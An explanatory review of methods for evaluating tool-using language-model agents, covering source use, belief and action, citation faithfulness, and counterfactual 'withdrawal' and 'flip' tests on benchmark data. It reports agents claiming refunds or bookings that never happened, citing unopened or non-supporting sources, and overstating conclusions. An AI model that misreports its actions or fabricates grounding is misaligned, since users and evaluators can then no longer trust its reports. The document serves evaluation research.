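# Separating source use, belief and action in evaluations of tool-using language-model agents

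## What happens between a source and an action

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and acting until the task ends. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change bookings, edit software and do research. Evaluating an agent is harder than marking the answer to a question because the agent looks things up, reaches a conclusion and takes an action, and each of these stages can go wrong while the others go right. An agent can cite a document that had no influence on its answer. It can also report the correct conclusion and then act against it, or take the correct action based on a mistaken conclusion. To learn why an agent failed, or whether it would still succeed if the case changed slightly, researchers have to measure the stages separately.

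### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to do things like look up a bill or move money. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model continues with either another request or a final answer. It receives each tool's description and results, but not its code.

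At each step the model can draw on prior knowledge, which it learned in training, and on its context window, the text it can refer to while it generates. The window contains the model's instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far, the tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. The largest windows of the Claude models hold a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but accuracy and recall decline as a window fills, and some systems summarise earlier parts of a long conversation to make room. A billing record that an agent read near the start of a long run may therefore reach the later steps only as a line in a summary.

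Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and this text takes up space in the context window. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default, but Anthropic's software removes it for older ones.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and loop. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it as having a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. According to *SkVM* (2026), some harnesses offer file and web search tools, while others offer little more than reading, writing and running commands. An agent may therefore fail to use a record because its harness never showed it the record.

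For this reason Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of model and harness together. One of its examples is the model Claude Opus 4.5, whose score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, went from 42% to 95% after engineers repaired faults in the test and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. They made both changes at once, so the harness's share of the gain is unknown. (Confusingly, the software that runs the tests and grades them also goes by the name of harness, usually "evaluation harness".)

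A trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results and actions. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight even though the airline's database holds no reservation. Most tool calls in a trajectory only read information. A consequential action is a tool call that changes something outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund.

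### One refund, in three stages

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that the shop has charged them twice and asks for the second charge back. The account shows two charges, C1 and C2, of $49.99 each. The shop refunds duplicates, meaning second charges for the same order, but two equal charges can also be separate purchases of the same item. The agent has to decide whether C2 is a duplicate and, if so, refund it. It has tools for looking up a charge, issuing a refund and writing to the customer. The case is adapted from a benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

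In a run where everything works, the agent looks up both charges. The record for C2 gives the amount, the same order number as C1, and a note that the charge is eligible for a refund. In its written reasoning, the agent notes the shared order number and concludes that C2 is a duplicate. It calls the refund tool with C2 and $49.99, the tool returns the refund number R42, and the agent gives that number to the customer.

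Source use is the causal effect of a retrieved source on what the agent concludes or does. The agent has used the billing record if a different order number in it would have changed the agent's conclusion or action. Opening the record or mentioning it in the reply is not enough. Belief is what the agent takes to be true of C2 when it acts. Action is what the agent then does: whether it issues a refund, and whether the refund is for the right charge and amount.

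Evaluators can observe the agent's action directly in the trajectory, but they have to infer source use and belief. Tool results show what information the agent had available but, as Lin and colleagues point out, do not establish what the model relied on internally.

### What "belief" means

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but evaluators do not need to settle that question. They use "belief" as a working term for a measured quantity, roughly how far an agent's outputs treat a given statement as true, without implying anything about consciousness.

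In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give a model many differently worded prompts about one case and infer from its responses a latent belief, which is a single number between 0 and 1. They judge that number by how well it predicts the model's responses to other prompts. If it predicts them well, "belief" is a useful description of the model, whatever the right philosophical account of belief may be. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly treats a model as holding a belief when its answers stay consistent across related questions.

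A belief in this sense is specific to a moment in a run. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shift appreciably as they reason. The refund agent might put the probability that C2 is a duplicate at 0.6 after reading the customer's message and at 0.95 after seeing the order number. An evaluator who wants to explain the refund therefore needs the probability just before the refund call.

Evaluators can use four kinds of evidence about what an agent believes. They can ask the agent whether C2 is a duplicate, or how probable that is, and the answer is a reported belief. They can look at the agent's choices, such as whether it issues the refund or which bets on the matter it would accept. If they have access to the model's internals, they can train a probe, a small statistical model that estimates the belief from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).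 This estimate is a decoded belief. They can also read the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts.

### How the stages come apart

The table shows six ways the refund case could go. In all of them C2 really is a duplicate, so the right action is to refund it.

| Run | Part played by the billing record | Belief about C2 | Action | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound run | Read, and decisive | Right | Refunds C2 | Correct |
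| Record cited but ignored | Read and cited, but the agent went by the customer's word | Right | Refunds C2 | Correct |
| Prior knowledge or luck | Never opened; the agent assumed that equal charges are duplicates | Right | Refunds C2 | Correct |
| Wrong belief, right action | Misread as showing a separate order | Wrong | Refunds C2 anyway, because the customer insists | Correct |
| Right belief, wrong action | Read, and decisive | Right | Apologises but issues no refund | Wrong |
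| Wrong belief, wrong action | Misread as showing a separate order | Wrong | Declines the refund | Wrong |

Four of these runs leave the same refund in the shop's database, and a common way of scoring agents checks only the database. In τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service conversations, a run passes if it ends in a state equivalent to a target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this as a single yes-or-no check that overlooks the properties of the trajectory. Such a check gives the sound run and the lucky guess the same mark. It also gives the two failures the same mark, although one agent misread the record and the other understood it.

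Scoring only the agent's final message is even cruder, because the agent can report a refund that never happened. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, grading only the reply overstated four systems' success rates by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with grading that also checked the trajectory and the final state.

Unsound passes occur regularly in tests. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) searched runs on the airline tasks of a τ-bench successor for changes that an agent made without first getting the information the airline's policy required. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the final state is correct. Across six models, 8% to 17% of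 the runs that changed something reached the correct final state without a required check. The method only detects missing lookups, so it would catch the refund agent that never opened the record but not the one that opened it and ignored it.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a much higher figure, finding that between 27% and 78% of the successes τ-bench reported for three models contained a hidden violation of procedure. But it counts more kinds of violation, including misstated policies and unanswered customer questions, and its judge was GPT-5, one of the three models tested. The two results are consistent if unsupported actions are only some of the faults in passing runs.

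There is still a case for scoring results. Anthropic warns that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, and it advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. This is a good argument against prescribing the steps an agent must take to issue a refund, but a weaker one against checking whether the agent had grounds for the refund when it issued it. Anthropic's own sketch of a test for a refund agent requires an identity check among the tool calls as well as a processed refund in the final state.

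The merged score matters most to the developer who has to fix the agent. If the agent misread the billing record, a clearer record or a second lookup may help. If it correctly concluded that C2 was a duplicate but issued no refund, better records won't help, and the developer has to examine the instructions about when to act or how the model gets from a conclusion to a tool call. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of this second kind, from a model that moves through a small maze drawn in text. In each, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a direction was blocked, but chose that direction anyway. A better map would not have helped in any of these cases, though three examples prove only that the combination occurs.

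Fixing one stage can leave the others unchanged. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a guard that inspects each state-changing call before it goes through. The guard stopped wrong actions but did not help an agent that failed to reach the right one. On 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse, the share it got right in all four attempts rose from 75% to 100%. On 26 tasks where it should make a permitted change, the share stayed at 19%.

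Passing runs also need repairs, which differ from case to case. Blocking the refund tool until the agent has looked up the charge would prevent the lucky guess, but it would not fix the agent that cites the record and ignores it, since that agent has already looked up the charge. The agent that misreads the record and then gives in to an insistent customer has two faults that cancel out. If its developer fixes only the second, the agent will refuse a refund the customer is owed and fail a case it previously passed.

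## What a citation shows about the use of a source

In the refund case, one agent cites the billing record for C2 but bases its answer on what the customer said. A reviewer who follows the citation finds the same order number as on C1, as the agent wrote, and has no reason to suspect that the agent relied on something else. Readers tend to take a citation like this as proof that the source exists, that the agent opened it, that it is relevant, that it supports the statement, and that it helped to cause the statement. Researchers check these five claims by different methods.

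### Whether the source exists and the agent opened it

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents (which search the web and write long reports with citations). Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not load. Some of these pages had existed but gone offline, so the researchers looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy, and 3% to 13% of all addresses fell into this group. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the "invented" pages may have been real. The problem is fairly easy to fix. When three models could call a tool that checks addresses, under 1% of their final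 citations were broken.

An agent's trajectory often shows whether it opened a page, which the finished report can't show. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured the share of cited links that agents had opened. Across four sets of research questions, the share was 9% to 19% for OpenAI's Luna 5.6, 16% to 30% for its Sol 5.6, and at most 4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

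An agent can know something about a page it cites without visiting it, because search tools return excerpts along with the links. Luna worked mostly from excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. The Claude models' search results are encrypted, so the researchers could not tell how much of each page those models had seen. A visit also doesn't show that the agent saw the whole page. The open research agent QUEST visited up to 74% of the pages it cited, but a separate model read them and passed back only an extract chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal.

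### Whether the source supports the statement

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a procedure for checking citations in bulk. A parser, which is ordinary software and not a language model, finds the citations in a report and splits the text into sentences. It then pairs each sentence with its source. If a citation stands at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation of their own. The procedure then downloads each cited page and makes three checks:

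- **Link Works:** the page loads and returns readable content.
- **Relevant Content:** the page is about the same topic as the sentence, in the judgement of a language model.
- **Fact Check:** the page supports the facts, figures and dates in the sentence, again in the judgement of a language model. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, leaves the fact out or is unclear.

The researchers ran 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. The table orders the models by Fact Check score. Its second column gives the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations.

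| Model | Valid reports | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
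| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the sentence that cited it less than half the time. A reader who clicks a few links and sees that the pages look relevant will overestimate how often they support the text.

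Onweller and colleagues found that when they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92% for both. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The absolute scores are somewhat uncertain. The parser's rule about uncited sentences may assign a source to a sentence that the agent never meant that source to support, which would lower the Fact Check score. The researchers also calibrated the judging model by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Neither problem obviously explains why the same procedure gives one model 77% and another 39%.

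Sources can also support a claim to different degrees, which a yes-or-no check misses. Singha Roy and colleagues compared each main conclusion of research reports with all the evidence in the report's cited documents. One report claimed that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, it only eases. On a five-point scale of overstatement, at least 22% of every system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. A language model assigned the scores, and a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions it flagged, so the true rates are probably lower.

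The agents seem to overstate conclusions partly because they don't read their sources. When the researchers put the full text of the cited documents in the context window and told the model to stay within the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone reduced the share much less.

### Whether the source helped to cause the statement

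All the checks so far compare a statement with a source. None of them shows where the statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew the distinction that later work has adopted. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a system fetches documents and a model answers with their help.) A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation of a document for a statement has to meet three conditions:

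1. The document is among those that the model retrieved as context.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal impact on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" It answers that it is Berlin and cites a document that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. But any large language model has learned this fact in training, so it may have generated the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases. Post-rationalisation only becomes visible when it goes wrong, for instance if the model cites a second document that mentions Berlin's night-life but says nothing about capitals.

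How likely a citation is to be faithful depends on the order in which a system retrieves, writes and cites. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to attach. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the model had no document in its context when it wrote. Others retrieve documents, write an answer without citations and then run a second search to find support. The documents from the first search may well have shaped the answer, but the citations come from the second. Citations have a good chance of being faithful only if the model writes them together with the answer while the documents are in its context, and even then they may not be. A research agent may follow all these orders in a single run, since it can draft a paragraph and then search for a source for a sentence it has already written.

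### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested a more promising kind of system, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. From its answer they took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", appended the phrase to a different passage, and asked the question again. Because a phrase without context is not evidence for anything, they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

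The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had earlier judged the passage relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the passage for another statement, and 12% when the passage was a random document. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as unfaithfulness in up to 57% of citations. Read literally, that overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage for a planted phrase in the condition most likely to produce such a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

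Two years later Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that measures how often the model cites the passage when nothing has been planted in it. For relevant but uncited passages this rate is zero by construction, so the whole effect is due to the planted words. For passages that the answer already cites elsewhere, the model cites the passage somewhere in the answer 100% of the time without planting and 79% to 90% of the time with it, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

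With the control in place, the model followed the planted words in 14% of cases on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used. The rates were 15% and 9% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on web pages. The two studies differ in the model, the length of the planted phrase and the counting method, so no single change explains the drop from 57%. The rate evidently depends on the setting, and a figure from one dataset does not describe a model in general.

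In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model was asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then appended four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still there.

The model may have answered from memory, or it may have taken the name from the right article and gone wrong only when it chose the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that citing the cartoon passage might count as obedience, since their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words were in that one. They did not check by hand how often each explanation fits. The test does show that the model's citations partly follow matching words. Since pasting four words into a passage can change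 the citation, the citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. The comparison would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points or more. However, the agents worked from fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they search for themselves.

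Evidence from a model's internal activations supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. Much of the decision depended on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity, such as Uganda. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The decision to cite can therefore occur alongside the process that produces the answer without depending on it, at least in a small model that answers one-fact questions from one-sentence documents.

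When several sources support the same fact, an agent's citations can depend on how the sources are formatted. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) replayed 113 searches by a GPT-5.4 agent in which two documents supported the same fact, and rewrote one of the two either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the plain one, but it was uncertain whether the agent was also more likely to cite the document at all. In a smaller set of reruns with identical inputs, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document changed, so the citations in a single answer are partly due to chance.

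A list of citations can also omit sources that affected the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed retrieved passages one at a time and had a small model answer again. In their worked example, removing one cited passage made little difference, while removing any one of seven uncited passages changed the output. This is best read as an illustration, because it is a single case and the method's threshold labels about half the passages influential however small their effects.

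### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

A legal verdict is supposed to depend on the rule it names, so law is a good place to look for citations that didn't influence the answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven models of 8 to 70 billion parameters without giving them tools. The prompt gave the facts of a case and the legal question, and told the model to name the authority it relied on. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the researchers asked whether the facts violated Article 8, on private and family life, and separately whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. They made similar swaps with the subject areas of US Supreme Court opinions and with the obligations in confidentiality agreements.

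The researchers took three main measurements. Engagement is whether the reasoning names the authority that the question asks about. Verdict change is whether the model's verdict differs between the two versions. Commitment before naming is whether the model settles on a verdict before it first names the authority, which would suggest that it added the authority afterwards. They estimated the model's current verdict from its activations at the end of each sentence, and counted the model as committed from the earliest sentence after which the estimate stayed the same.

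Models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less reliably, in 30% to 77% of the human-rights and Supreme Court cases and 43% to 50% of the contract cases, depending on the model. No model was found to commit to a verdict before naming the authority, but the measure may not have been able to detect this. The prompt required models to name the authority, they nearly always did so in their opening sentence, and the verdict was first estimated only at the end of that sentence.

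An unchanged verdict can be legitimate, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore drew a further sample of cases in which the correct answers differ, for example because the Court found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A model that answers both questions correctly in these cases has to change its verdict. The five models they tested this way changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of the human-rights cases, 33% to 67% of the Supreme Court cases, and 50% to 67% of the contract cases, though there were only 10 to 12 contract cases per model.

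This deals with the objection about identical correct answers, but a model can also consider Article 3 fully and still be wrong about it. An unchanged verdict in this sample means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, which could be a mistake of that kind. Some of the models were not very accurate even on the original human-rights cases, where one got 48% right.

A changed verdict is also ambiguous evidence that a model used the article, because swapping the article changes the question too, and models sometimes change their verdict for no good reason. In the human-rights cases, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. Replacing the real article with a made-up authority changed 10% to 52%, and for two of five models this had a larger effect than swapping one real article for another. Most tests used 30 cases per model, so the exact rates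 are uncertain.

In a further test, Sadhu and colleagues left the question unchanged but replaced the name of the cited precedent in excerpts from US court decisions with "Doe v. Roe". The model had to choose the correct legal holding from five, and its choice changed in at most 22% of cases. But the rest of the excerpt may contain everything needed to choose correctly, in which case a careful lawyer could ignore the name too. The study does support its narrower conclusion that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. They say themselves that "consulted" in the paper's title is shorthand.

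### What a citation check can certify

A citation check can show that a source exists, that it is relevant and, as far as the judge can tell, that it supports the statement. If the check includes the agent's trajectory, it can also show whether the agent opened the source or saw an excerpt. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, even if the model could have answered without the source. Wallat and colleagues argue that it is not enough in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether they support the answer.

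A failed check can rule out influence. A page that never existed influenced nothing, and retrieving a document did not produce a sentence if none of the document's text reached the context window before the agent wrote that sentence. But a source that does not support a claim may still have influenced it. When the refund agent misreads the billing record as showing a separate order, the record causes its mistake. The citation is incorrect, and therefore unfaithful by the three conditions, even though the agent used the source.

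A set of correct citations also does not show that the agent looked at a fair sample of the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes this point about research agents, whose early findings influence what they search for next and when they stop. Every statement in a report can have a supporting source even if the documents the agent never read support the opposite conclusion.

Checking a citation cannot establish that the source affected the agent's conclusion. A refund agent that relied on the billing record and one that relied on the customer's word can cite the same record in identical words. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change the record and run the agent again, because a single run cannot show what the agent would have concluded from different evidence.

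## Testing whether the evidence changed the answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no evaluator can tell from a single run whether the answer depended on the evidence. For any run, there could be two agents, A and B, that make the same tool calls, read the same results and give the same answer, but would respond differently to other evidence. If the evidence were reversed, A would change its answer and B would repeat the old one. An evaluator who has only the original run sees the same material for both agents and must give them the same score, even though only A's answer depends on the evidence.

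The proof requires only that such a pair could exist, so trajectories can still be informative. An agent that computes the right quantity and then answers may be more likely to resemble A than B. Experiments are needed to measure how often real agents resemble B.

A language model can give the same estimate from two forms of the same evidence, yet give different estimates once new evidence is added. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about a coin, either as a written-out record of 64 tosses or as the number of heads and tails in those tosses. An ideal reasoner would treat these as the same evidence. The researchers matched the two forms on the model's current estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. In five of six models, the estimates then diverged by factors of 1.6 to 2.5. Some models held more firmly to the record and others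 to the count.

### Building the paired variants

Zhang and Li's solution is to run the same agent on paired variants, which are versions of one test case that leave the evidence intact (null), remove it (withdrawal) or reverse it (flip). They mainly used BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. Such studies measure how active each gene is in each of many cells, and the agent receives the study's data files. One question asks which of four genes served as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The benchmark's answer, or key, is PECAM1. The method has six steps:

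1. **Fix a reference statistic.** Before the runs, the researchers choose a calculation that decides the question. For the tendon, it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 comes out highest.
2. **Make the versions.** The null version shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames cells and donors. The withdrawal version deletes PECAM1. The flip swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 now looks like the marker.
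3. **Check each edit.** The researchers recompute the statistic on every file, including the raw counts. It has to stay the same in the null version, leave the question undecided after the withdrawal, and pick the new answer after the flip.
4. **Remove leaks.** During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name in the header of a compressed file. The data files also contained precomputed summaries of the original values. The researchers therefore pass every version, including the original, through one program that drops the summaries and writes all files in the same form.
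5. **Run the agent on every version.** Each run has the same prompt, a fresh workspace and no web access. The agent gives an answer, its confidence, and a judgement of whether the data support the answer.
6. **Repeat the runs.** Most agents ran three times on each version. Differences between runs on the original data show how much the answers vary by chance.

Step 1 excludes most questions. Of the 193 in this part of BAISBench, only 22 could be decided by a single statistic, and for four of those the original data did not support the answer key. That left 18 questions from 13 studies.

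The same method works for the refund. A rule replaces the reference statistic: C2 is a duplicate if its order number matches C1's. The null version reorders the record's fields, the withdrawal blanks C2's order number, and the flip gives C2 a different order number from C1's. The flip also has to change the record's note about refund eligibility, because an agent could otherwise follow the note without comparing the order numbers.

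### Scoring the response to each change

An agent earns credit for evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) on a question only if it answers the original correctly and also responds to both the withdrawal and the flip:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(F) = c′ ]

Here a(E), a(W) and a(F) are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawal and flip versions, c is the key, and c′ is the answer that the flipped data support. The term flag(W) means the agent explicitly reports that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. A strict variant accepts only this report after a withdrawal, not a change of answer. The formula excludes the null version, and the researchers check separately that answers stay the same on it.

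The paired runs also separate correct answers by how the agent appears to have reached them. The last column shows this breakdown for agents that correctly refund C2 in the original case.

| Route | After withdrawal | After flip | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Follows the new evidence | Says the record no longer settles the matter, and declines when the order numbers differ |
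| Elimination | Keeps its answer | Follows the new evidence | Still refunds C2 because the order history shows no second purchase, but declines when the order numbers differ |
| Withdrawal only | Changes its answer or flags the gap | Keeps its answer | Holds back when the number is missing, but refunds when the numbers differ |
| Recalled | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Refunds in every version, on the customer's word or by assuming that equal charges are duplicates |
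| Other | Either | Gives a third answer or none | Closes the case without a decision |

Only the derived route counts towards EGA. The route names describe patterns of behaviour, and the agent's actual reasoning may differ. The elimination route is the most debatable. An agent that finds three of four genes inactive in endothelial cells, and concludes that the missing gene must be the marker, has used the data to make a valid inference from a closed list. This route earns no EGA credit, so even when EGA is low, the data may have contributed to the correct answers it leaves out. The formula can also be too generous, because an agent that changes its answer by chance after a withdrawal still meets the condition for a changed answer.

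### What the agents did

Zhang and Li tested five models in the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, and also ran one of them, Sonnet 5, in a biomedical harness called Biomni. "Credit after withdrawal" is the benchmark score for giving the answer in the old key after the evidence for it has been withdrawn.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flags withdrawal | Credit after withdrawal | Follows flip | EGA |
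|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 28% | 72% | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude models in Claude Code answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% with only the question and a short background. Their EGA was 41%. Their answers stayed the same 98% of the time after a null edit and 98% of the time after a rerun with no edit, so chance explains little of the gap between their accuracy with the data and their EGA.

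On the tendon question, Opus 5.5 looked for the deleted gene and reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and received full credit. Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting, meaning that the edit shows up in the agent's observations but not in its answer. Across the Claude runs, agents reported in 35% of withdrawal cases that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those cases they still gave the answer in the key.

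The answer format accounts for much of this. The agents had to pick an option, and none let them report that the data were insufficient. With that option added, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on intact data, and credit for the old key after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

In the flips, the data support one of the listed options, so a forced choice cannot explain the results. The Claude agents followed the flip in 61% of runs and kept the old key in 30%. Adding the extra option only reduced the credit for the old key from 30% to 21%.

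The figures for single models are rough because there are only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often Opus followed a flip runs from 39% to 80%. Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, but part of its EGA lead comes from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing. Under the strict variant, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

### Hiding the names of the genes

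An agent might miss a flip because it analyses the data badly or because it recalls a different answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced each name with a code such as G21386, in both the data and the text. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recall what a gene was known for.

The accuracy of the Claude agents without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data fell only from 94% to 91%. They now followed 93% of the flips instead of 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The GPT agents changed in the same way. So the agents could read the flipped data all along, but what they knew about the named genes kept them from following it. The codes also hide other cues that a name carries, so the researchers call prior knowledge an important explanation but not the only one.

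Four genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, support the same conclusion. Their data are synthetic, so the agents have little to recall. The Claude agents' answers changed in line with the flipped data in 53% of cases. Two runs on unchanged data agreed in only 47% of cases, so imprecise analysis seems to be the main limit here.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

In another flip, the researchers moved the activity of the gene RHO, a textbook marker of rod cells in the retina, from rods to cones in the data. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" based on what it knew of biology. A careful scientist might do the same, and the agent was right to suspect the column, which the researchers had altered.

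Zhang and Li reply that most runs that keep the old key never mention a conflict. They add that agents followed flips that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell-type proportions, only slightly more often (67% of runs, compared with 61% overall). They also object that agents are suspicious only of evidence that contradicts the expected answer.

These replies are weaker than they look. The 67% comes from seven questions, and the researchers accept that a second analysis is defensible for two of them. Without those two, the rate at which agents followed the flip, averaged by question, is 80%, against 58% for the eleven questions whose flips altered the activity of genes. The 80% rests on only five questions, with agents always following the flip on four and never on the fifth, but the difference is in the direction the objection predicts.

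An agent may also notice a conflict without mentioning it. Only 13% of the runs that kept the old key after a flip claimed full support from the data, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the flip. A reasoner who doubts surprising measurements more than ordinary ones would also be selectively suspicious. Hiding the gene names does not show whether the agent was reasoning this way or reciting from memory, because it removes both the legitimate reason for suspicion and the cue to recite.

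The wording of the questions adds to the doubt. The tendon question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and the study did use PECAM1, whatever the edited file contains. An agent that reads this as a question about the study is correct to answer PECAM1. In that case the benchmark is at fault, which supports Zhang and Li's criticism of the score more than their criticism of the agents.

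Whether an agent should trust its data or its memory depends on how reliable each is. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, express this with Bayes' rule. When a supplied source and a model's memory disagree and at most one is right, the odds in favour of the source are the odds that sources in this setting are right in such conflicts, multiplied by how many times more likely the specific evidence is if the source is right than if the memory is right. A rule such as "always follow the source" does not account for how often sources in this setting are right in such conflicts.

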